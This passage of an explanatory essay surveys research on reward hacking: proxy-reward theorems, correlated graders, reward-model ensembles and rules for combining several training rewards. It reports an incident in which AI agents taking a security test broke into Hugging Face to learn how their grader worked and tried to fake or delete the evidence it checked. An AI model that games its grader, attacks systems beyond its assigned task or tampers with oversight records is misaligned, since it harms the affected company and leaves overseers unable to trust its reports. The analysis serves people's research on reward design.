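| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises to 20 and then falls below its starting point. Designers who checked only the early results would conclude that the proxy worked.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest value. The proof is that if diversity were still above its minimum, the robot could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to raise revenue, so it wouldn't have settled.

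The same reasoning applies to a robot that keeps revenue and quality separate. As long as some diversity is left, the robot can trade it for more of both, so its current plan is dominated. Every plan on the Pareto front for revenue and quality therefore leaves diversity and well-being at 0, and so does the maximin plan. Adding diversity to the proxy raises true utility to 17.3, with revenue, quality and diversity at 5.77 each, but well-being still falls to 0.

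In this example the loss is small because no attribute can go below 0. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can grow without limit. Suppose each extra unit of revenue uses up one unit of well-being. The first unit of revenue adds 4 to utility and each further unit adds half as much as the one before, while each lost unit of well-being subtracts 1. After three units, utility is up by 4 + 2 + 1 − 3 = 4. But revenue can never add more than 8 in total, so after 20 units utility is down by about 12, and it can keep falling as long as well-being can.

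The general condition is, roughly, that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or bad. When this holds and the missing attribute can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push utility below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee. The condition fails if, for example, revenue and well-being are always worth the same per unit, because trading one for the other never changes total utility.

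The theorems hold for any optimisation method, but they assume that all the attributes compete for the same resources, and some may not. For example, an assistant that learns more chemistry could give advice that is both more useful and safer, even if its developers score only usefulness. The model applies best to a system that has already made such easy improvements.

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar effect among employees who divide their effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. A school that pays teachers for their pupils' test results gives them a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract may be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure the other task perfectly.

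That result assumes that people do some of each task without a bonus, perhaps because they enjoy the work. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the behaviour it had before reinforcement learning. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from that behaviour, which weakens the incentive to pursue the measured criteria regardless of other effects.

### Holding the rest steady or changing the score

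Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, as one remedy, making the robot leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. In the example, though, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units of resources, so the robot couldn't improve anything and utility would stay at 16. It is also hard to tell a robot to preserve many attributes that nobody has listed.

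Another remedy is for a person to watch the results and regularly replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This isn't guaranteed to work if the robot can waste resources, because it could destroy much well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume a robot that takes only what it needs from unmentioned attributes. The person builds the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. At the start these are revenue and quality, which add 0.5 units of utility, compared with 0.07 for the other two. Small steps then raise true utility until all four attributes reach 5 and matter equally. At that point the person should stop the robot.

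Another approach combines the two remedies. At each step, the proxy includes only the attributes that matter most and least, and the robot holds the others constant. Under standard assumptions about diminishing returns, this leads to the best possible state.

These remedies require a person who can tell how much each attribute currently matters, including those too hard to include in the score. This is plausible for content diversity, which an editor can judge by looking, but less so for community well-being, which may decline slowly and for many reasons. The remedies make the most sense when people can recognise a loss they couldn't have specified in advance.

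### More graders and shared errors

A developer who has the right criteria but doesn't trust the grader can add more graders. Suppose *k* graders mark an answer's safety. Each grader's error averages zero and has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two graders have a correlation of ρ. The average of their marks then has an error variance of

(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*.

| Number of graders | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
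|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.505 |

Averaging the scores of ten graders removes 90% of a single grader's error variance if their errors are independent, but only 45% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of graders is as accurate as two with independent errors. A developer who already has ten similar graders would benefit more from adding one that makes different mistakes than from adding another 90 like them.

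These figures don't apply when optimisation selects answers for their high marks, because an answer can get a high mark either because it is good or because the graders overrate it. Suppose true safety also has a variance of 1, everything follows a bell curve, and the assistant writes 100 answers and sends the one with the highest average mark from ten graders. If the graders' errors are independent, that answer is about 2.4 points safer than average, and its mark is 0.24 too high. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is only 2.0 points safer, and its mark is 1.1 too high.

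Rare flaws make the problem worse. If one answer in 100 contains a phrase that wrongly adds 10 points to its safety mark, the average mark rises by only 0.1, so a developer who tests the graders on random answers may miss the flaw. But an assistant that writes 500 answers and sends the one with the highest mark has a 99% chance of producing at least one with the phrase, and will probably send one of those.

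If only one of the ten graders has this flaw, averaging cuts the 10-point error to 1 point, and taking the lowest mark removes it. Neither rule reduces the error if every grader has the flaw.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) tested ensembles of five. Since human judgments are expensive, they followed an earlier design by Gao and colleagues in which a large reward model stands in for people. This "gold" model had 7 billion parameters and compared pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They reversed a quarter of its judgments at random to imitate disagreement between people, then trained much smaller reward models on the result. The five models in an ensemble had the same training data and differed only in their random starting values and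 the order of the data.

Scores from several models can be combined by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose four models give a flawed answer 3 and a fifth wrongly gives it 10, while all five give a better answer 4. The flawed answer wins on the average, 4.4 to 4. The better answer wins on the lowest score, 4 to 3. It also wins if the penalty is half the variance, which reduces the flawed answer's score to about 0.5 and leaves the better answer's at 4.

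In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble was used to choose one. When the training data included the reversed judgments, the gold model's score eventually fell under the averaging rule but not under the two cautious rules. All three rules achieved a higher final score than a single reward model, by up to about 75% with the reversed judgments and about 30% without them.

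Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

The design suited ensembles because random reversals give the reward models no consistent mistake to learn. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied three tasks: summarising posts, writing helpful replies and writing summaries that agree with their source. They used human judgments for two of the three. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then trained each one five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

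The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. On post summaries, the largest averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both post summaries and helpful replies. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more, and so tended to miss each other's errors. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

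Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, and that ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did best. But the ensembles still missed errors that all five members made. Training for factual agreement produced summaries that were too short. A very short summary contains few claims that could be false, so each reward model could easily learn to favour brevity. Training for summary quality produced wordy summaries, and training for helpfulness led assistants to overuse formulaic layouts. Using the lowest of the five scores generally worked less well than the other rules for combining them.

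The two studies suggest that ensembles work well against errors that arise by chance during training, but poorly against errors that the data or the task makes likely. Later researchers have tried to reduce the computation ensembles need and make their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs in which several scoring heads share one network, and others that average the parameters of models trained under different conditions. Sharing more of the network saves computation but removes some of the differences between members that make an ensemble useful.

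### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

An ensemble includes only reward models that somebody has trained. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every possible reward that has a given correlation *r* with the proxy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They calculate this correlation from the behaviour of a reference policy, an existing policy that the new one should improve on, so a proxy can agree well with the true reward in situations that the reference policy visits and still be badly wrong elsewhere.

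Let *P* be the new policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. Let *D* be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two policies behave. The true reward then improves by at least

*r* × *P* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*D* − *P*²).

With *r* = 0.8, *P* = 1 and *D* = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 standard deviations of the true reward. If further training doubles *P* to 2 but raises *D* to 13, the bound falls to 1.6 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.2, so the true reward may have got worse. Because the agent maximises this bound, it has a reason to stop while the proxy reward is still rising.

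The guarantee holds only if the true reward has the stated correlation, *r*, and the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does. Developers seldom know *r*. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for managing blood sugar.

They tested the method in five simulated settings, with five training runs each, against an earlier method that also penalises departures from the reference policy. Their method had better worst-case results and stayed competitive on the true reward. The result on the true reward is more informative, because the method trains for worst-case performance. In the language-model setting, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly and had a lower worst-case result.

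A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features whose weights are unknown. It did best when the worst-case reward used only those features, but lost its advantage when that reward also included features the agent had never seen. In the pandemic setting, for example, the proxy covered infections, the level of restrictions and how smoothly they changed, while the true reward also included political costs, weighted as heavily as infections. The broader method held up better because it didn't assume that the list of features was complete.

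### Giving less weight to uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses disagreement to discount the value of actions. The agent has five estimates of each action's value and rewards from three simulated human annotators. It divides the average estimate by 1 plus a weighted measure of the disagreement within each group. If an action's average estimate is 8 and the measure is 3, its adjusted value is 8 / (1 + 3) = 2, so the agent would prefer an action with an average estimate of 5 and no disagreement.

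Singha tested this on a 10 × 10 grid where the agent should reach a goal worth 10 points but can collect 4 points by entering a trap. In the last 100 training episodes, an ordinary learning agent made about 4,290 visits to traps and Singha's agent made 274, a reduction of 93.6%. The average reward also fell, from 165.87 to 1.23. Singha explains that the agent gives up the traps' rewards by design. But we would expect a higher average if it had usually reached the goal, so it may have avoided the traps without learning the task. Another comparison on a grid of the same size lists 10 visits and 141, which makes the absolute numbers hard to interpret.

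The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where the estimates or annotators disagree most. The wordy summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' study show how this can fail. When all the reward models score an answer too highly, their agreement makes the score look reliable, and the agent has no reason to discount it.

### How often reward models choose the sound answer

Developers can also test a reward model directly by pairing a sound answer with one designed to fool it. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,203 such pairs, 419 of them from an existing set of general questions. For the rest, lawyers wrote or revised questions and sound answers about law, policy and compliance. A language model then added one specific fault to each answer while keeping its length and structure, and law students checked the results.

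Eight reward models, each of which gives an answer one overall score, were tested on 967 pairs of answers set aside for that purpose. They gave the sound answer the higher score in 67.53% to 84.07% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models weren't always more accurate, since one with 20 billion parameters got 79.94% and one with 3 billion got 82.83%.

Some failures are much larger than the averages suggest. When the faulty answer left out appropriate caveats, one model scored the sound answer higher only 21.43% of the time. An assistant trained on that model's scores would learn to sound more certain than it should.

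The detailed results also suggest where an ensemble might help. In one group of answers that relied on false or unsupported authority, two of the eight models chose the sound answer less than half the time, but the other six chose it in at least 83% of pairs. Combining the models could correct many of the errors in that group. It would probably correct fewer in one group with faulty legal reasoning, where only one model exceeded 70%. This is a guess, because the percentages don't show whether the models failed on the same pairs.

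Liu, Bo and colleagues also propose a fix that compares how a reward model represents sound and faulty answers internally, then makes its final score less sensitive to the differences that caused scoring errors. This raised accuracy on the targeted faults by an average of 21.1 percentage points and had little effect on accuracy on other faults. Developers can apply the fix without retraining the model, but they need examples of each fault first.

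None of the tests compared these reward models with similar ones that score several criteria separately. The tests show that a single score can be wrong in ways that its average accuracy hides, but a separate safety score could have the same weakness. A merged score can also fail because of the rule that combines its parts, even when those parts are accurate.

### Simpler measures and narrower tasks

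In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the grader checked whether an agent had found the right answer but not whether it had used the intended method. The agents wrongly believed it checked both. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 700 of them joined the attack mainly to learn how the grader worked.

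OpenAI has responded by expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completes a task as well as whether it does. These graders reward an agent for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This fills a gap in the score, since many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. But the agents cheated even though they believed there was a second check, and many looked for ways to fake or delete the records they expected the grader to read. A criterion for permitted methods is therefore only useful if the agent can't tamper with the evidence used to assess it.

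The economist Daron Acemoglu argues for fewer demands on each system in an October 2026 article, published in Social Europe as *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* and in The Korea Times as *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*. He blames incidents like this one on training models relentlessly to improve imperfect measures, such as user approval and task completion. Developers train the same large model for coding, then legal work, then mathematics, and he suspects that learning to score well on each task distorts the model's behaviour elsewhere. He would use simpler measures, which he thinks are harder to game, and confine each application to a clearly defined field with measures chosen for it.

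Acemoglu suspects this distortion occurs but offers no experiment to test it. Holmström and Milgrom's work does give his second proposal some support. They found that employers may do better to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that strong incentives for the first kind don't draw effort from the second. An assistant that only checks whether a contract contains certain clauses needs fewer criteria than one that advises a client on whether to sign it.

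His case for simpler measures is weaker. A security test that checks only for the right answer is about as simple as a measure can be, and the agents still cheated. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, removing attributes from the proxy without also limiting what the robot can affect only gives the robot more attributes to sacrifice. A simple measure is easier for people to understand and check, but it works best when the task is so narrow that the score omits little of importance.

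Assigning a narrow task isn't enough either. The agents were assigned to exploit one weakness in one piece of software, but they attacked another company. Acemoglu's proposal would be more likely to work if the application also lacked the access or the skills to do anything else, though this would sacrifice some of the versatility that developers want from general models.

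## What experiments with several training rewards have found

Developers of general models usually reward several things at once. A model trained to solve mathematics problems, for example, may earn separate rewards for being correct, being brief, and putting its answer where a program can find it. Most training combines these rewards into one number before each update, so experiments that compare multi-reward methods mostly compare rules for combining them.

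### Ways to combine training rewards

Li, Woo and colleagues note in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) that developers who use weighted sums retune the weights for each project and trust that some choice of weights will work.

Constrained RLHF and Safe RLHF, two forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), maximise one reward while holding another to a limit. During training, they multiply the limited reward by a weight that grows while the model misses the limit and shrinks once the model meets it. Safe RLHF also collects human feedback on each objective separately.

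MO-GRPO and GDPO modify GRPO, the procedure that compares each answer with others to the same question. GRPO calculates an answer's advantage by merging its rewards, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's spread. MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately in this way and then adds the results. GDPO does the same, then normalises the total.

Suppose a group of eight answers has one that is correct but long, five that are short but wrong, and two that are long and wrong. GRPO with a plain sum gives the correct answer and each short one the same advantage, 0.58. MO-GRPO gives the correct answer 1.35 and each short one 0.40, because correctness is rarer than brevity in this group. If none of the eight were correct, correctness would have no effect on the update under either method.

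Rewarded soups combine models instead of rewards. Developers train one copy of a model on each reward and then take a weighted average of the copies' parameters. They can therefore wait until after training to decide how much weight to give each copy. Li and colleagues didn't test this method.

Gunjal and colleagues (2025) use rubrics to train models on answers that no program can check. A rubric lists the points that a good answer should cover, and a grader judges the answer against that list to produce the reward. A developer can see which points an answer missed, but the model usually still trains on a single total. Li and colleagues tested Rubric Dropout, which leaves out some rubric items at random during training. Their results concern how to combine the items and can't show whether a rubric is better than a single overall grade, because they didn't compare the two.

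### How an easy reward can displace a hard one

Li and colleagues study what happens when developers add a secondary reward, such as brevity, to a primary one, such as correctness. In their simplified model, each reward is either 0 or 1, and a language model given a question can try to solve the problem, aim only for brevity, or do something that earns neither reward.

Two numbers describe the question. The first, η, measures how compatible the rewards are, and is the chance that an answer earns both of them. It is the same whether the model tries to solve the problem or aims for brevity. The second, ρ, is the chance that an attempt to solve the problem earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the chances are:

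| Result | Tries to solve the problem | Aims for brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | η = 0.10 | η = 0.10 |
| Correct only | (1 − η)ρ = 0.81 | 0 |
| Brief only | 0 | 1 − η = 0.90 |
| Neither | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) = 0.09 | 0 |
| Average sum of the rewards | 1.01 | 1.10 |

A model that tries to solve the problem is right 91% of the time, compared with 10% for one that aims for brevity. The sum of the rewards is still 0.09 higher for the model that aims for brevity, because it always earns some reward, while the other sometimes earns none.

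More generally, let f(1,0) be the merged reward for a correct but long answer and f(0,0) the merged reward for an answer that is neither correct nor brief. If the aggregation rule is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two rewards makes no difference, the advantage of aiming for brevity is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)[f(1,0) − f(0,0)].

Here that is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. The gap disappears only if every answer earns both rewards or every attempt at the problem succeeds.

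Li and colleagues prove that when η and ρ are below 1, GRPO with a symmetric rule eventually makes the model aim for brevity every time, whatever it did at first. The rule must also reward one success more than none, and two at least as much as one. The proof tracks the average effect of each update, so it ignores the randomness in which answers the model samples.

In one calculation with these values of η and ρ, the model started out trying to solve the problem 45% of the time and aiming for brevity 5% of the time. It tried to solve the problem more often at first, but after about 10,000 updates it aimed for brevity 99% of the time. With η = 0.8, ρ = 0.5 and a different starting point, the drift toward brevity took about a million updates.

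Whether this drift is harmful depends on what the designer wants. If the designer values correctness at *w*₁ and brevity at *w*₂, the model should try to solve the problem only when ρ × *w*₁ is greater than *w*₂. A designer who values the two equally has no reason to object to the drift. The theorem therefore shows that equal weights are dangerous for a designer who cares more about the harder reward, and the obvious remedy is to give brevity a smaller weight.

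### Why a smaller weight may not be enough

That remedy works if training directly maximizes the average merged reward. The model then learns to solve the problem as long as the weight on brevity is less than ρ times the weight on correctness. GRPO can undo this because it divides by the spread of the rewards.

Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and none of the eight answers to a hard question is correct. Two are short, so they get a reward of 0.1 and the other six get 0. Subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each short answer an advantage of 1.73. The advantage would be the same if brevity's weight were 0.9 or 0.001, because the weight cancels out.

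Such groups are common when ρ is low. Li and colleagues calculated that when no answer can earn both rewards and ρ is 0.2 or below, the model ends up pursuing the secondary reward, even if its weight is a thousandth of the primary one's. This happens even if the model begins by trying to solve the problem 85% of the time.

A variant called Dr.GRPO omits the division, so in theory a small weight on brevity keeps its effect. Li and colleagues tested Dr.GRPO only with equal weights, so their experiments do not show whether dropping the division and giving the secondary reward a small weight would solve much of the problem.

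### Crediting the second reward only after the first

Li and colleagues propose a gate, which gives credit for the secondary reward only when the model has earned the primary one. They call the method Trust-Anchored Gating. If *P* and *A* are the primary and secondary rewards, the merged reward is

*P* × (1 + λ*A*) / (1 + λ),

where λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. In the example above, trying to solve the problem now earns 0.505 on average and aiming for brevity earns 0.1. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then leads the model to try to solve the problem every time, for any positive λ, provided that ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

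The gate comes close to giving correctness strict priority over brevity, except that it doesn't favor the shorter of two wrong answers. It still produces a single score, although the program has to measure correctness and brevity separately.

Someone also has to decide which reward is primary. Li and colleagues automate this by training a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps. They then measure how unlikely the original model was to write what each copy writes, and choose the reward whose copy changed least. This method picked correctness in every test. The copies trained on secondary rewards changed 2.8 to 23 times as much as the copy trained on correctness.

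Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward reflects what people want. If the main goal were a skill the original model rarely showed, learning it might require a large change, and the test could select the wrong reward. A designer who already knows that correctness matters most can skip the test.

### What happened in training

The main experiments trained two small Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. In one test, the secondary reward favored answers shorter than 200 tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. In the other, it favored negative final answers, as a faulty grader might, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer.

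The results below are for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the share of 1,498 new problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct.

| Training | Pass@4 with brevity reward | Average length in tokens | Pass@4 with negative-answer reward | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
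| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Constraint with a learned multiplier | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 91.9% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

With the brevity reward, every method except the gate produced a model that wrote a bare guess of about nine tokens. The gate cut the average length by 44% compared with training on correctness alone and lost about five percentage points of pass@4. The gate also wasn't very sensitive to λ. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% as λ varied from 0.25 to 4.

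The bare guesses beat the untrained model because the program cut answers off at 512 tokens. The untrained model's answers averaged 497 tokens, so most of them probably reached that limit before they were finished.

Taking the lower of the two rewards did badly for a different reason from the sum. It gives nothing to a long correct answer, just as it gives nothing to a short wrong one. The model could earn the reward early on by guessing, since even a nine-token guess was right about a fifth of the time. So maximin, which picks the balanced answer about the drain, can discourage a model from learning the harder task when each reward is all or nothing.

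Li and colleagues' constrained version maximised correctness while requiring at least half of all answers to earn the secondary reward. This was a harsh requirement in the second test, where half the answers had to be negative but very few correct answers are. Once the model met the requirement, the multiplier fell to 0 within about 20 steps and training continued on correctness alone, but the model didn't recover. By then it probably produced too few correct answers to learn from. A designer worried about losing accuracy would set the minimum on correctness instead, which Li and colleagues didn't try.

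MO-GRPO's failure is more surprising, because the method strengthens the signal from rare correct answers. However, it does the same for any rare reward, so when most of a model's answers are long attempts at the problem, an occasional short guess gets a large advantage for brevity. Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO in general. In their calculations with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, the method drifted towards brevity when η was below 0.18. Above that value, the outcome depended on how the model started.

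The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 preserved accuracy in one of the two tests on Qwen3-4B. On Qwen3-1.7B, they also failed to preserve it in the negative-answer test. Rubric Dropout, which in Li and colleagues' version ignored the secondary reward for a random half of the groups, had the same mixed results.

### Other models and tasks

Programming tests gave similar results. When Qwen3-4B earned a second reward for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, pass@4 was 0.350 with an equal-weight sum and 0.595 with the gate, compared with 0.593 when only correctness was rewarded. With a limit of 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, the sum led the model to write programs that exited immediately, and pass@4 fell to 0.108, compared with 0.585 with the gate. These figures come from only 185 problems.

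The gate's advantage was much smaller when Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on easier problems with a brevity limit of 128 tokens. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed between 0.55 and 0.62 with the equal-weight sum, because the model learned to reason within the limit. It was 0.627 with the gate and 0.766 with training on correctness alone. How much an added reward lowers accuracy therefore depends partly on whether the model can already do the main task in a way that also earns that reward. This is rarely possible with the negative-answer reward, and there the sum reduced the same model's accuracy to 0.061.

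The problem can appear late in training. With an equal-weight sum and the negative-answer reward, the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, matched the accuracy of correctness-only training for most of the run. Its accuracy then collapsed to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for correctness-only training.

These experiments are convincing evidence that training on a sum of rewards can ruin performance on a task that the sum explicitly rewards. They are weaker evidence about ordinary assistants. The tasks were short, a program could check every answer, and the researchers invented the secondary rewards to create a known conflict. The theorems assume two rewards that are each 0 or 1. A gate also needs a clear line between success and failure, which is harder to draw for advice about a blocked drain. Li and colleagues leave cases with several equally important rewards to future work.

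### A total that rises while accuracy falls

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of failure with rewards that developers commonly use. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with equal rewards for answering correctly, using a required format and keeping to a length limit. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn 2 points, while a correct answer that misses the other two targets earns 1.

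As these answers become common, few groups contain a correct one, so training does little to push the model back toward solving problems. Yuan and colleagues respond by adjusting the weights during training, raising the weight on a reward that lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving.

For example, suppose the average rewards are 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9 for each of the others, and all three vary equally and improve at the same rate. With the default settings, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.32 and the others about 0.34 each. A correct answer that misses the other targets now earns 2.32 points, and a short, well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.68.

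The table gives average scores out of 100 on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| GRPO, fixed double weight on accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 74.9 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
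| GDPO, adaptive weights | 57.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 63.1 |

With fixed weights, all three methods left the model less accurate than it was before training. Adaptive weights made it more accurate, but much of the gain in format and length was lost. A developer who valued the three rewards equally would prefer any of the fixed-weight models. So the adaptive method, like the gate, succeeds only if accuracy matters more than the other rewards.

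Doubling the weight on accuracy was a weak test of fixed weights. Accuracy had a weight of 1.5, and format and length had 0.75 each, so a correct answer that missed both the format and length targets earned the same reward as a short, well-formatted wrong one. A larger weight on accuracy would have broken the tie. In groups with no correct answers, though, GRPO's division by the spread would still have cancelled the larger weight's effect, as long as format and length kept equal weights.

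Normalising the rewards separately helped here. GDPO was 15 points more accurate than GRPO at equal weights, whereas MO-GRPO collapsed in Li and colleagues' tests. The two methods differ slightly, but the tasks probably explain more of the difference in results. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve over half of the problems and had 3,000 tokens for each answer, so it had more chances to earn all three rewards together. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that MO-GRPO can keep to the primary task when the rewards are compatible enough. Neither group tested this explanation.

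Yuan and colleagues also trained models to answer questions with citations. On one set of questions, equal weights raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness score from 21.7 to 14.8. Adaptive weights raised the citation score to 77.0 and the correctness score to 65.3.

When the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the choice of weights hardly mattered. The three scores tended to rise together. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 78.9 with equal weights and 79.5 with adaptive ones. But the same reward model produced both the training rewards and the final scores, so this test couldn't reveal errors in that model.

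### When a second reward helps

A second reward can also reduce reward hacking. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained image generators with rewards that included GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for. When GenEval was the only reward, the generators often drew the right objects but simplified the background or left it out.

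Adding a reward from HPS, a model trained on human preferences between pictures, produced richer scenes that still contained the right objects. It reduced and delayed the reward hacking, but the model could still end up relying on shortcuts if training went on long enough, so the researchers recommend stopping early. They illustrate the improvement with sample pictures, which can't show how long the delay was.

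They also guide training with a separate estimate of each reward, because a single shared estimate led to slow progress when the rewards had different scales. With equal weights on three rewards, their version of one image generator scored 0.924 on GenEval, compared with 0.771 for GRPO. GRPO did slightly better on the other two rewards, so their version's higher total came entirely from GenEval.

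The second reward, HPS, helped in this case because it partly measures whether a picture looks good, which GenEval doesn't measure. In Li and colleagues' mathematics tests, by contrast, the correctness reward already measured the main goal accurately, and the second reward gave the model an easier way to earn points. Before adding a reward, a developer can therefore ask what the current rewards miss and how a model could earn the new one without doing the main task.

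The answers also affect which remedy is suitable. The negative-answer tests show that a gate protects the main task even from a faulty secondary reward. But a gate would do little about an incomplete primary reward. Adaptive weights don't need a primary reward, but they favour whichever reward is lagging. If one of the rewards were for negative answers, which are rare at first, the method would probably raise that reward's weight and speed up the collapse. Yuan and colleagues warn that their method doesn't check whether the rewards are sound.

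Penalties for moving away from the model's original behaviour did not reliably fix the problem in either setting. In the image experiments, a penalty slowed training, but the pictures had similar faults once the reward reached the same level. In Li and colleagues' tests, a weak penalty didn't prevent the collapse, and a penalty 100 times as strong stopped the models from learning much.

### Learning several rewards from comparisons

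These experiments all start with separate rewards, but developers often have only people's comparisons between two results. Drago and colleagues try to recover the separate criteria from such comparisons, using the four labels that include "equivalent" and "incomparable". Their work is mainly theoretical, with a small grid-world example.

The method scores each label, and a higher score makes a label more likely. The scores for "first is better" and "second is better" depend on the total difference between the options across the criteria. The score for "incomparable" depends on how much the differences vary between criteria. The score for "equivalent" is constant.

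In the drain example, answer A scores 7 points higher than C on usefulness and 7 points lower on safety. With one plausible choice of settings, the model assigns "incomparable" a probability of 84%. Answer B scores higher than D by the same 1 point on both criteria, and "B is better" becomes the most likely label, at 47%.

This design also explains why the labels can't identify three or more criteria. Suppose one option leads another by 2 points on the first criterion and trails by 1 on each of the other two. In a second case, it leads by 1.73 on the first, trails by 1.73 on the second and ties on the third. The differences add up to 0 and have the same variance in both cases, so each label is as likely in one case as in the other. With enough varied comparisons, the labels identify the equal-weight total. A developer could therefore train a model on that total without knowing the separate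 criteria, but couldn't use a gate, which requires knowing whether the model has met the primary criterion.

If the learned model has two criteria and reproduces a person's labels exactly, any policy that maximises a positively weighted sum of the learned criteria is also undominated on the true ones. However, these policies may not cover the whole Pareto front. If the learned model understates how strongly the criteria conflict, even extreme weights on the learned criteria correspond to more balanced weights on the true ones, so the developer may never see the policies that strongly favour one criterion.

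## Scoring AI systems with one ranking or several results

Training has to turn several rewards into one update, but people who test a finished model can publish the results separately and let readers combine them. Many testers publish a single ranking anyway, because buyers and journalists want to know which model is best and can't learn that from separate scores alone.

### How a composite index is built

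The simplest composite score is an average. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index in January 2026 from ten tests in four groups: agent tasks, coding, general ability and scientific reasoning. The index was a weighted sum in which each group supplied a quarter of the total, so a model could make up for weak coding with strong scientific reasoning.

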